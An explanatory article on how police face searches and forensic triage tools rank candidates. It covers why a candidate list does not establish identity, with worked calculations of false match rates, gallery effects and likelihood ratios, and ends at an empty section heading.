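# Keeping a human analyst in charge of AI face matching and triage in forensic work

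## How face searches and triage tools produce their results

Facial recognition technology is software that estimates how alike two faces are, which is roughly the definition that POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology, gives in a 2026 briefing. The software does not recognise anybody the way a person does. Police forces use it mainly to identify an unknown face from a CCTV recording, a doorbell video or a social media photograph, for example. Forensic units that examine seized phones and computers hold far more files than anyone can open, so they use software to choose which files a person should look at first. They call this triage. In both jobs, a program ranks a very large number of items and people then look at the ones ranked highest.

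For at least 120 years, police in Scotland have compared crime-scene images with photographs of people previously arrested, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025). Officers originally did this by hand, and software now makes it feasible across a whole country's photographs.

### The Police National Database

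The UK's Police National Database, an intelligence system shared by police forces, is a good example because several public bodies have described and tested its face search. The government set up the database after the 2002 murder of two schoolgirls in Soham and the inquiry that followed, and it went live in 2011. It combines records from all 43 forces in England and Wales, the Scottish and Northern Irish police, and bodies such as the National Crime Agency. The system has had face search since 2013, with an upgrade in 2021, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. Cognitec supplies the software. The government plans to give forces a replacement made by Idemia in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* (November 2026).

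A face search runs against a gallery, which is a database of known faces. Here the gallery consists of custody images, the photographs that police take of people they have detained. The Home Office says that users can search about 19 million of them, while POST gives a figure of 16.5 million facial records. Most of the gap is probably due to images that police had not enrolled for face search. According to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, the database held over 19 million custody images, of which police had enrolled 16 million.

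Forces often hold several photographs of the same person, so none of these figures is a count of people, and the Commissioner could not establish how many individuals the database covers. A search can also return someone who has never been convicted. The High Court ruled in 2012 that keeping the images of innocent people was unlawful, but the Commissioner found that hundreds of thousands of unlawfully retained images remained.

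UK police forces ran 252,798 retrospective facial recognition searches in 2024, according to POST. The Home Office put the rate at around 25,000 a month in December 2025. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reported in November 2026 that the police inspectorate had since found more than 300,000 search requests a year. Use varies widely between forces. In the year to March 2026, two forces made over 25,000 requests each and several made fewer than a thousand. Some forces also search their own local databases.

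### From a CCTV still to a list of candidates

Suppose a shop's camera records a man taking cash from the till, and nobody in the shop knows him. The investigator, the officer who runs the case, has the recording but not the man's name.

A face search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person that someone has chosen to search with. Its quality affects every later step. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* describes how officers and staff go through footage, capture a suspect's face from different angles, crop the stills and sometimes enhance them. The user guide for the national database specifies a face turned towards the camera, in a file of no more than 500 kilobytes. Shop cameras tend to hang from ceilings, so the investigator may not have a front-facing image.

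The software then locates the face within the picture, a step called face detection. Next, it extracts features from the face and converts them into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face in every later step. Developers train current systems on large collections of face images, and the training determines what the numbers capture. They need not correspond to anything a person could measure with a ruler. People often describe the template more loosely, as the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner does, as a set of measurements such as the distance between the eyes or from the eyes to the tip of the nose. Extraction occasionally fails. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software with 3,513 probe images of people who were in the gallery, and one image yielded no usable template (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025).

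Next, the software compares the template of the probe image with the template of every image in the gallery. Each comparison produces a similarity score, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how alike the two templates are. The scale is specific to the software, so the same score may mean something different in another company's product. A score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80 per cent chance that the two images show the same person.

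Millions of comparisons produce millions of similarity scores, nearly all of them useless. The National Physical Laboratory describes two settings that limit the results. One is the maximum number of images to return, and the other is the threshold, the similarity score below which the system returns no candidate. The remaining gallery images form the candidate list, ordered from highest similarity score to lowest.

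Suppose the five highest scores for the man at the till are 0.91, 0.84, 0.79, 0.62 and 0.41. With a threshold of 0.8, the list has two faces, and with a threshold of 0.6, it has four. The scores and their order stay the same. Without a threshold, the search fills the list to its maximum length, even if the man has never been arrested and the gallery holds no photograph of him.

The police user guide that the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner cites gives a maximum of 50 results per list, but the laboratory assumed up to 200 for its test and noted that real lists may be somewhat shorter.

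Raising the threshold excludes more people who merely look similar, but it also excludes some of the people the police are looking for. The laboratory's test used a gallery of about 180,000 images and probe images of generally good quality. With no threshold, the right person ranked first in 99.9 per cent of searches for people who were in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.9, that figure fell to 91.9 per cent, but no search for a person outside the gallery returned anyone.

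Police chiefs faced the same trade-off in 2024, when the laboratory found that the national system, at the setting then in use, returned more false matches for some demographic groups than for others. The police raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and, according to Biometric Update, lowered the setting again later that month after officers complained of the effect on their work. The candidates an investigator receives, if any, therefore depend partly on a policy decision about where to set the threshold.

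### Review and hand-over

The search is now over and nobody has identified the man at the till. The list goes to an analyst, the general term for a person who assesses what the system has returned. At this stage the analyst is a reviewer, whom the Home Office calls a specially trained operator. The reviewer looks at the probe image and at each candidate and judges whether any of them could be the same man. (An examiner, who compares two faces feature by feature and may report to a court, does slower work with different duties.)

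An analyst can easily dismiss some candidates. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner gives the example of a search for an older, bald white man that returns a young black woman with a full head of hair, because the two templates happen to be close. The Commissioner therefore calls the system a shortlisting tool. Candidates who look like the man in the still are harder to dismiss.

If the reviewer believes that one of the candidates is the right person, the image goes to the investigator. The Home Office's public guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), says that the investigator then makes additional checks and follows the usual investigative process. Both people are supposed to look at the faces, and the investigator is also supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

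That last duty exists because the police treat the result as intelligence, not evidence. Intelligence tells an investigator where to look. It can justify pulling a file, checking an address or asking where someone was on Tuesday, but it does not prove to a court who the man at the till was. When inspectors examined police practice in 2026, some of the less experienced investigators did not understand that they had to corroborate a potential match, according to *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a statement from HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales.

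At least in Scotland, which has published its figures, most searches never get as far as a hand-over. Police Scotland ran 3,813 searches of the national database in 2023–24 and obtained 57 leads, or about one for every 67 searches, which suggests that reviewers spend most of their time on lists that produce no lead. This rate doesn't measure the software's accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the people in the probe images were in the gallery, and a search for someone the police have never photographed should find nothing. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner also points to the poor resolution of Scotland's own custody images, which may keep the software from finding people who are in the gallery.

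### Comparing two images, and searching a live crowd

The search for the man at the till is one-to-many, meaning that it compares one probe image with a whole gallery. The same software can also make a one-to-one comparison, which scores a single pair of images. A phone does this to unlock for its owner, and an airport gate does it to check a traveller against a passport photograph. In both cases somebody has already claimed an identity, and the software only has to test that claim. A one-to-many search starts with no claimed identity, and any stranger in the gallery might resemble the probe.

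In forensic work, people do the one-to-one comparison. The police have a suspect, perhaps from a candidate list or a tip, and want to know whether he is the man in the footage. An examiner studies the two images and reports an opinion. In *Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*, submitted to Parliament in September 2021, White, Towler and colleagues wrote that they knew of no court case in which a party had put forward the software's own one-to-one comparison as evidence. Courts relied on human experts, whose judgments, the researchers added, are also prone to error.

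Searches also differ in when they happen. The search described so far is retrospective, meaning that the police run it after the offence, using a recording they hold. In live facial recognition, a camera in a public place captures passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist, a fairly short gallery of people whom the police or the courts want to find. When a score clears the threshold, an officer nearby receives an alert, compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live systems, according to POST, and in 2024 such systems scanned 4.6 million faces. A phone app falls between retrospective and live search. Officers in South Wales and Gwent use it to photograph someone who cannot or will not give a name.

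Live and retrospective searches both compare one face with many, but their false matches affect different people. A false alert from a live camera affects the passer-by, who is in front of an officer and can at least produce identification. A false match in a retrospective search harms someone in the gallery, as the National Physical Laboratory points out, rather than the person in the image. The person in the gallery may have been in another city when the image was taken and will not know that the search took place.

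### Triage of seized files

A triage tool sorts the files on a seized device. When police seize a computer in a child abuse investigation, forensic staff copy its files, which can number in the hundreds of thousands. The tool calculates a hash for each file, a short string of characters that is the same for every identical copy. It then compares the hashes with those of images that police have already seen and classified, which in the UK are held in the Child Abuse Image Database. Files with known hashes do not need to be reviewed again. For the rest, the tool uses other clues, such as the date and device recorded in the file, or a trained program's estimate of how likely the picture is to be of the kind police are looking for. Face matching can also help. Software in the national database detects the faces in each new case, groups those that seem to belong to one person, and compares them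 with faces from all earlier cases. Police Scotland has had this function since July 2023, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner notes that it also reduces the number of disturbing images officers have to view. The examiner then has an order in which to open the files. A file low in that order may still be harmful, but the examiner will open it late, or not at all if time runs out.

### Three separate questions

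In the example of the man at the till, the top candidate might have an old conviction for theft and live two streets away. An investigator could ask whether he is worth looking at, whether he is the man in the still, and whether he stole the money. The candidate list bears directly on the first question, and for that purpose it does not have to be right often. If a reviewer can discard nine poor candidates in a few minutes and the tenth is the thief, the search was worth running.

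Judging whether the custody photograph and the still show the same man depends on those two images and on how reliably anyone can compare them. A high place on the list means only that he looks more like the man in the still than most other people in the gallery do. He could rank high even if the thief was never in the gallery.

Even a correct identification does not prove that the person committed the offence. The still may show a customer who paid and left ten minutes before the theft, or the camera's clock may be wrong. To establish what he did, the investigator needs other evidence, such as the full recording, a witness, the cash or a check of his alibi.

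Everyday police language blurs these distinctions by using the word "match" throughout. Official descriptions of the national database use it both for an image the software returns and for the reviewer's judgment that two faces belong to one person. An investigator who hears that there has been a match can easily take that to mean the police have found the thief.

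## Why a ranked list can find a suspect but cannot establish identity

The man at the till resembles his top candidate more closely than he resembles almost anyone else in the gallery. How likely the two are to be the same person depends heavily on factors the candidate list does not show, above all how many faces the software compared and how likely the gallery was to contain the thief's photograph.

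### How many strangers clear the threshold

The false match rate is the share of single comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. Suppose this rate, f, is one in a million, which is realistic for good photographs. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern software can do at least this well while missing fewer than 1 per cent of genuine pairs. A phone with this false match rate would be very secure, since only one stranger in a million could unlock it.

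A search of the Police National Database makes 19 million comparisons, one for each custody image. At a false match rate of one in a million, about 19 images of the wrong people will clear the threshold. A search of N images with a false match rate of f produces N × f false candidates on average.

The chance of getting at least one takes another step. A comparison with the wrong person stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them stay below it with probability (1 − f)^N. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore:

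1 − (1 − f)^N

The US standards institute NIST, which runs large public tests of face recognition software, gives this formula in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*. With 19 million images and a false match rate f of one in a million, a search is practically certain to return a false candidate. The chance is still 85 per cent at one in ten million and falls to 17 per cent at one in 100 million. Reducing it to 5 per cent requires a rate of about one in 370 million.

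Small tests cannot measure false match rates that low. Edakoth and colleagues had almost nine million comparisons and still found too few false matches to study thresholds stricter than one in a million. The size of the test gallery also matters. The National Physical Laboratory's test gallery was roughly a hundredth the size of the national database. If one search in a thousand produced a false match in a gallery that small, the formula would predict about one in ten in the national database.

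The formula simplifies by treating the comparisons as independent, with one good image per person, but police galleries often hold several photographs of the same face. Suppose everyone had four images, and the four always scored alike. The 19 million images would then belong to 4.75 million people. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, the average would still be 0.19 false images per search, but they would appear in groups of four, so only about 5 per cent of searches would return any.

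It also assumes that any two people are equally easy to confuse, but false matches are more common between people of the same sex, similar age and similar origin. In *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from NIST, Grother (2026) describes an algorithm with a nominal false match rate of about one in 33,000. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35 from the same region, the rate ranged from about one in 24,000 to one in 1,550. NIST's fuller version of the formula therefore multiplies the size of each group in the gallery by the false match rate between that group and the person in the probe image, then adds up the results. As *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification* (2021) points out, people from groups with many images in the gallery will then get more false candidates when the police search for them.

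A minority of algorithms adjust their scores so that false candidates do not become more common as the gallery grows. NIST warns that the formula does not apply to these algorithms, which can only be tested by running actual searches. For the rest, the formula gives a fair idea of the scale of the problem.

### Whether the person is in the gallery at all

Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025), in *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, note that most academic research on face searches assumes the person being searched for is in the gallery. The police can't assume that, and a search without a threshold returns a top candidate whether or not the person is there.

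When face-matching software always returns someone, the chance that the top candidate is right is p × h, where p is the chance that the person in the probe image is in the gallery and h is the hit rate, here the share of searches for people in the gallery that put the right person first. Suppose the police run 1,000 searches with a hit rate of 0.99. If 500 of the people are in the gallery, the software puts the right person first in 495 searches and a wrong person first in the other 505, so the chance that the top candidate is right is about 50 per cent. If only 200 are in the gallery, it drops to about 20 per cent, even though the hit rate is the same.

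A threshold helps a great deal, because many searches for people outside the gallery then return nothing. The false positive identification rate, F, is the share of such searches that still return at least one candidate. Say it is 5 per cent. If 100 of the 1,000 people are in the gallery, the search finds 99 of them. Of the 900 who are not, 45 produce a false candidate. The police then have 144 results, of which 99, or 69 per cent, are right. As a formula, the chance that a returned candidate is right is roughly:

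p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × F)

It is only rough because it leaves out searches in which the person is in the gallery but the software puts someone else first. A stricter threshold lowers h as well as F, but the table keeps h at 0.99 throughout. The table's last column uses the 17 per cent that a false match rate of one in 100 million produces in a gallery of 19 million.

| Chance that the person is in the gallery (p) | Top candidate is right, no threshold | Returned candidate is right, F = 5% | Returned candidate is right, F = 17% |
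|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 85% |
| 20% | 20% | 83% | 59% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% | 23% |

Trials of live facial recognition in London showed the same effect in practice. The Metropolitan Police reported a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, while researchers at the University of Essex reported 80 per cent. White and colleagues explain that the police divided the errors by everyone who walked past the camera, while the university divided them by the people the software flagged. Both figures can be correct. Very few passers-by are on a watchlist, so false matches can make up most of the alerts even when they are rare among passers-by.

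An investigator cannot look up p for a particular case, because nobody knows in advance whether the person in the image is in the gallery. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) describes this uncertainty as one of the two persistent problems of real searches, along with poor images. Common sense gives some guidance, since a man who steals from shops every week has probably been in custody before, while a teenager on his first theft probably has not. The police can raise p by searching a bigger gallery, such as one that includes driving licences, but that also raises N, the number of people in the gallery.

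*Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) uses an expert's report from Robert Williams's lawsuit to describe the face search in his case, in which Detroit police wrongly arrested him over a shop theft. Michigan's state police searched about 49 million images, including current and expired licence photographs, with two algorithms that returned 243 candidates each. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list, and the other list did not include him. Neither list contained his current licence photograph, although it was in the gallery.

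That pattern should have raised doubts. Bhatta and colleagues propose checking a top candidate by looking at where his other photographs rank. If he is the man in the probe image, they should rank high too, but if he came first because of a similar beard or expression in one picture, they will probably be far down the list. In one of their tests, half of the searches were for people in the gallery. When another photograph of the top candidate ranked second, the person being searched for was in the gallery about 85 per cent of the time.

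Pangelinan and colleagues tried a different check, running each probe image through ten separately trained copies of one algorithm and accepting a candidate only if all ten ranked the same person first. With very low-resolution images and one photograph per person in the gallery, the check accepted a candidate in 28 per cent of searches for people who were in the gallery and 2 per cent of searches for people who were not. When the person was in the gallery, the accepted candidate was nearly always the right one. But the reliability of a match still depends on p, the share of searched people who are in the gallery. At those rates, an accepted candidate is right about 90 per cent of the time if half of the people are in the gallery, and about 60 per cent of the time if a tenth of them are. The researchers also warn that in a much larger gallery the copies might more often rank the same lookalike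 first.

### Why the wrong candidate looks right

The software selects only for resemblance, so a wrong candidate will be a lookalike. If an officer picked a custody photograph at random, anyone could see that it showed someone else, but the best match among 19 million may well be a man with the thief's jaw and hairline. An analyst who notices these features is partly noticing why the software listed him. In the Williams case, the analyst reported several features consistent between the two images, despite the poor quality of the probe image.

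Larger galleries produce closer lookalikes, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with American police photographs in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*. They searched for eight men in galleries that excluded each man's own photographs, so the top match was always a stranger. That stranger's average similarity score was 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images, 0.249 in one of 5,000 and 0.406 in one of about 24,000. Students who had memorised the original face also picked the stranger from the largest gallery out of a lineup more than twice as often as the strangers from the smaller galleries.

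Eight men are a small sample, and the difference in score between the two larger galleries was not quite statistically significant. But it was in the expected direction, and NIST observed the same tendency in over 300,000 searches of galleries of 1.6 and 12 million people. The gallery in the Williams case was about two thousand times larger than the largest one in the students' experiment.

As the gallery grows, the highest score from a different person tends to rise, while the score between two photographs of the same man does not. Software can therefore remain equally good at comparing pairs and still get worse at searching. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found this in galleries of 1,000 to 10,000 people. The error rate for pairs hardly changed, while the share of searches that ranked the right person first depended on the size of the gallery. Earlier work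 that Argueta and colleagues review suggests that this share falls by about the same amount each time the gallery doubles.

Some lookalikes are relatives. Grother lists twins and siblings among the causes of very high scores between different people in a gallery of 12 million police photographs. Clerical errors are another cause. If the police have recorded one man under two names, the software can appear to be wrong even when it finds the right face.

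A stricter threshold does not remove this problem, because it screens out the false candidates who look least like the person in the probe image and leaves those who are harder to tell apart. Edakoth and colleagues showed untrained people pairs of different people's faces that commercial software had matched. The participants accepted more than twice as many pairs from the strictest setting as from the loosest. A strict threshold still reduces total errors, but an analyst should not assume that a false candidate who clears it will be easy to rule out.

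### What a poor probe image changes

The hit rate of 0.99 applies to good photographs. Grother says that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the gallery, the photograph there is not too old, nobody has manipulated the probe image and it has only limited quality problems. His other caveats include twins and covered faces. An image from the camera above the till may well be too poor in quality to meet these conditions.

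Blur and low resolution lower the score between two images of the same person. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) shows that a stranger's face is then more likely to outrank the right one. Suppose the hit rate drops from 1 to 0.5 and one person in five is in the gallery. Without a threshold, the top candidate is right 10 per cent of the time instead of 20. The right face may still be further down, so reviewers have to look at longer lists, which sometimes contain over 100 images, according to White and colleagues.

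A threshold can deal with this by rejecting searches that use bad images, but whether it does depends on where the police set it. Pangelinan and colleagues found that the best threshold for their software varied from about 0.52 for good images to 0.30 for the worst, which had only about five pixels between the eyes. With images that bad, a threshold that suited good images rejected more than 98 per cent of the searched people who were in the gallery. Lowering it to suit the bad images let many of them through, but between 28 and 38 per cent of the people who were not in the gallery then produced a candidate too. Even when the person was in the gallery and the search cleared the lower threshold, the top face was the right one only 66 to 84 per cent of the time.

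A poor image can also raise the scores between strangers. Merino and colleagues tested another algorithm on pairs of photographs, at a threshold that normally lets through one pair of different people in 10,000. The software wrongly matched 2 of 32 pairs of strangers when the eyes were ten pixels apart, and 21 when they were five pixels apart. The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs, so these rates should not be expected in casework, but the results show that f depends on the images as well as the software. An investigator should not treat a high score from a small, blurred face like the same score from a passport photograph.

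### What an "85 per cent match" means

Each product scores similarity on its own scale, and the scores are not probabilities. If someone records a score of 0.85 as "an 85 per cent match", an investigator may think there is an 85 per cent chance that the candidate is the thief.

Grother compares two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using four algorithms. A 2024 algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and a 2025 algorithm scored it at 0.4118. Both were strong matches, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. Two algorithms from 2014 scored the pair at 2521 and 0.562, and both failed to match the photographs. Anyone who read the decimals as percentages would think the failed match, at 56 per cent, was better than the strong one, at 41 per cent.

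Even if a company rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 100, they would not be probabilities that two images show the same person. The software compares two faces and has no information about whether the thief has ever been arrested. The table above shows how much that matters. With F at 17 per cent, a returned candidate has an 85 per cent chance of being right when half of the people searched for are in the gallery, but a 23 per cent chance when one in twenty is. Two candidates with the same score could therefore deserve very different levels of confidence.

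False match rates can be misread in a similar way. If one pair of strangers in a million scores as high as these two images, a search of 19 million images will find about 19 strangers who score that high, and at most one person on the list is the thief. The rate therefore doesn't mean there is a 99.9999 per cent chance that the two images show the same man. To calculate that chance, an analyst needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the score occurs when two images show the same person than when they show different people, and has to combine it with how likely the candidate was to be the thief before anyone compared the images.

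### What a ranking does well

A search is still useful. Suppose again that there is a 20 per cent chance that the thief is in the gallery, and that each of the 19 million images shows a different person. Before the search, a person picked at random from the gallery has about one chance in 95 million of being the thief. After it, the top candidate has about one chance in five. No team of officers could achieve that gain by leafing through photographs, but the top candidate is still probably the wrong man.

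Good software can also find people in difficult photographs. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with pictures from other years. In some of these he wore sunglasses, stood in shadow or had turned his head by 60 degrees. Fifteen algorithms from around 2023 ranked the portrait first, with a high score. He repeated the exercise in 2026 with ten algorithms and harder pictures, including one in full profile, and only a few pictures still caused trouble. He tested only his own face, with pictures he chose himself, so the results don't give an error rate, but they do show that a ranking can work well when the right person is in the gallery.

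Grother distinguishes two uses of such a system. In an investigation, the software can return a fixed number of candidates without any threshold, because a person will review them. In what he calls "lights out" use, the software itself accepts the top result as correct, and it needs a threshold. For an investigation, even one good lead in five can be enough. If each lead takes an hour to check, the police spend about five hours for each thief they find, which is not much time for a burglary with no other leads.

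A false positive does little harm only if somebody checks it. White and colleagues warn against treating false positives as harmless because they are only leads, since an error at one stage can bias how people interpret later evidence. They think the danger is greatest when the gallery consists of plausible suspects, such as people who have previous convictions or live near the scene. After a shop theft, a lookalike from such a gallery may have a record for theft and live two streets from the shop. Both facts seem to support the match even though many other people in the gallery could share them.

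The most useful checks therefore do not depend on his face. Asking the shopkeeper whether the custody photograph looks like the thief largely repeats the comparison the software already made, and a lookalike has a good chance of passing. His fingerprints on the till, or proof that he was at work that afternoon, would be much more informative.

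## Turning a similarity score into evidence about identity

Suppose prosecutors charge the man from the candidate list and want to use the likeness between the still and his custody photograph as evidence. A witness can defend a statement of how much better the likeness fits the explanation that the images show one person than the explanation that they show two. Telling the court "that's him" claims too much, because that conclusion also depends on his alibi, the missing cash and everything else in the case. The court also can't use a similarity score of 0.8 on its own.

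Forensic scientists express the strength of such evidence as a likelihood ratio. The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* reports that examiners are moving from conclusions such as "it is a match" towards these ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) and the international standard ISO 21043 recommend.

### The likelihood ratio for a score

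For a similarity score s, the likelihood ratio is:

LR(s) = density of s among same-person pairs / density of s among different-person pairs

A density is the height of a smoothed histogram and shows how thickly the scores cluster around a value. It can be greater than 1, because it is the area under the whole curve that has to equal 1. If the density at 0.8 is 2.0 for pairs of images of the same person, about 2 per cent of those pairs score within a band 0.01 wide around 0.8. If the density there is 0.001 for pairs of images of different people, about one of those pairs in 100,000 falls in the same band. The likelihood ratio is 2.0 / 0.001, or 2,000.

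So a score of 0.8 is 2,000 times as common when the images show the same person. That doesn't make it 2,000 times as likely as not that they do. To get from one to the other, the court needs the prior odds, meaning the odds that the suspect is the thief before anyone compares the faces:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the thief could be any of about 10,000 local men and nothing else singles out the suspect, the prior odds are 1 to 10,000. Multiplying them by the score's likelihood ratio of 2,000 gives odds of 1 to 5, which is a probability of about 17 per cent. If a good tip had already brought the odds to 1 to 100, the same score would give a probability of about 95 per cent.

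An expert on faces has no special knowledge of other evidence, such as a tip or an alibi, so they should report the likelihood ratio and leave the prior odds to the court. The prior odds matter because a strong alibi can outweigh a large ratio.

### Choosing the reference pairs

The hard part is finding the two densities, which depend on the images in the case as well as on the software. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) describes how a laboratory can do this. The laboratory collects pairs of images that it knows show the same person or different people, keeps those that resemble the case in lighting, pose and resolution, and runs them through the same software.

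For the man at the till, each pair should consist of one still from a shop camera and one custody photograph. A laboratory that used pairs of passport photographs instead could get the ratio badly wrong. Suppose that among pairs as blurred as the real one, a score of 0.8 has a density of 0.8 when both images show the same person and 0.02 when they show different people. The ratio is then 40 instead of 2,000. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability that he is the thief drops from 95 per cent to about 29 per cent.

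The ratio also depends on who is in the pairs. Software more easily confuses people of the same sex and similar age and origin, so different-person pairs that mix men with women, or pensioners with teenagers, make the bottom number too small and the ratio too large. Durán and colleagues take features such as sex from the image of the unknown person, which makes sense because the comparison should be with other people who could have been the thief.

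*Improved likelihood ratios for face recognition in surveillance video* (Macarulla Rodriguez, Geradts and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for this matching. Software labels each video frame and each photograph of the suspect for features such as head angle, expression, glasses, beard and headgear, and estimates how useful the image is for face recognition. The researchers tried comparing only the frames and photographs with the most labels in common, discarding the worst pairs a tenth at a time, and merging all the frames into one template, giving better frames more weight. They then selected reference pairs with the same labels and quality, so that the densities for a dim, half-turned face came from other dim, half-turned faces.

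They also tested CodeFormer, a program that reconstructs a clear face from a poor picture, and found that it made the results less reliable. CodeFormer fills in missing detail from what it has learned about faces in general, so it may add features the thief didn't have. An investigator who enhances a still this way may get a clearer picture that is less reliable as evidence.

Even with a careful procedure, someone has to decide which features of the case matter. Durán and colleagues point out that in voice comparison, an expert who overlooks a relevant condition can make the evidence look stronger or weaker than it is. The same can happen in face comparison. Testing may not expose the mistake, because the expert will probably have chosen the test recordings or images based on the same wrong assumption.

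### Calibration and its test

The reference scores give two ragged histograms, which the laboratory has to smooth. Macarulla Rodriguez and colleagues use logistic regression. In its simplest form, it makes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio follow a straight line:

log LR(s) = a + b × s

In a step called calibration, the laboratory chooses a and b to fit the reference pairs. Ratios are well calibrated if, for example, a ratio of 100 occurs 100 times as often among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. *Likelihood ratio data to report the validation of a forensic fingerprint evaluation* summarizes this as "the LR of the LR is the LR".

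The laboratory then needs to test the system on pairs that it didn't use for the fitting. A common measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, define as:

Cllr = ½ × [mean of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + mean of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

The penalty rises steeply for ratios that are both large and misleading. If the system gives two strangers a ratio of 2, that pair adds about 1.6 to the second mean before division by the number of pairs. If it gives them a ratio of 2,000, the pair adds about 11. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, while a system that gives every pair a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, has a Cllr of 1.

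Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems across forensic science. In face comparison, the Cllr values they selected as closest to casework ranged from 0.12 to 1.662. A well-calibrated system that gives likelihood ratios of only 60 or 1/60 would have a Cllr of 0.12 if it favoured the wrong conclusion for one pair in 61. A system with a Cllr of 1.662 does worse than one that always gives a ratio of 1, so a court would do better to ignore its ratios.

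The reviewers could not establish what a good Cllr value is, because the studies used different images and the choice of images may affect the result more than the method does. They recommend that researchers test their systems on shared public datasets. Until that happens, a low Cllr in a company's brochure is weak evidence of how the system would perform on stills from a shop's ceiling camera.

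A high Cllr can come from poor discrimination, when the system can't separate same-person from different-person pairs, or from poor calibration, when it separates them but gives them the wrong likelihood ratios. To tell these apart, a laboratory recalibrates the test ratios as well as it can after the test, without changing their order. The Cllr after recalibration measures discrimination, and the drop from the original value measures calibration error. After recalibration, the fingerprint method had a Cllr of 0.14 on the marks its developers worked with and 0.11 on marks from real cases, so it separated pairs at least as well in casework.

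*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026) attributes 70 per cent of the Cllr in one study of glass fragments to calibration error. Face-matching software could have the same fault, ranking pairs almost perfectly while giving likelihood ratios of 2,000 where 40 would be right. An investigator who only wants a ranking would never notice the error, but it would be serious in court.

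Even the calibration part of the Cllr doesn't show whether a system overstates or understates the evidence. The Cllr also penalizes misleading support for guilt and for innocence equally, which van Lierop and colleagues acknowledge may not be appropriate in forensic work.

### When the suspect comes from a face search

The calculation so far treats an innocent suspect as an ordinary stranger. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, likewise describe the alternative to identity as two different people "selected at random from a relevant population". This assumption is reasonable when the police arrest a man because his fingerprints were on the till. If he is innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look like the thief.

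An innocent man at the top of a candidate list is there because he looks like the thief, and the likelihood ratio has to account for this.

Suppose the police searched a local gallery of 10,000 people and the top candidate scored 0.8. Each stranger in the gallery has a density of 0.001 at that score, so 10,000 of them together have a density of about 10. Dividing the same-person density of 2.0 by 10 gives a ratio of 0.2 for the top candidate. (Strictly, both densities should also include the chance that nobody else scored higher, but that chance is nearly the same in each and cancels out.) The same score that was evidence for identity by 2,000 to 1 for the man with the fingerprints is therefore evidence against it by 5 to 1 here.

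The prior odds also change, because the two possibilities are now that the thief was in the gallery and ranked first, or that he was not in it and a stranger ranked first. If there was an even chance that he was in the gallery, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 per cent.

Keeping the ratio of 2,000 is also correct, provided that the prior odds are those for one particular person in the gallery before the search. Those odds are 1 to 10,000, and the answer is again 17 per cent. Combining the ratio of 2,000 with prior odds of 1 to 1, on the grounds that the search has already pointed to this man, is an error. It counts the same resemblance twice and gives 99.95 per cent.

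A laboratory can directly measure the distribution of similarity scores for lookalikes. It searches a gallery for people it knows are not there and pairs each person with the top-ranked strangers. The gallery should be the same size as the one used in casework, since larger galleries produce closer lookalikes.

A second comparison, by an examiner or another program, needs the same care because the search has already selected faces that look alike. The examiner should therefore use a reference population of people whom a search picked out for looking like someone else.

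Hefetz (2025), in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, describes how the FBI wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, as the source of a partial fingerprint from a bag connected to the 2004 attack in Madrid. Mayfield was one of 20 candidates generated by the FBI's search. Three FBI experts and an examiner appointed by the court for the defence all confirmed the match, but the Spanish police later identified the print as another man's. Hefetz blames the limited quality of the print and the lack of an independent, blind re-examination, among other failings. The size of the search probably contributed too, because a close resemblance between two people's fingerprints is much more likely among so many prints.

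### Feature-by-feature comparison

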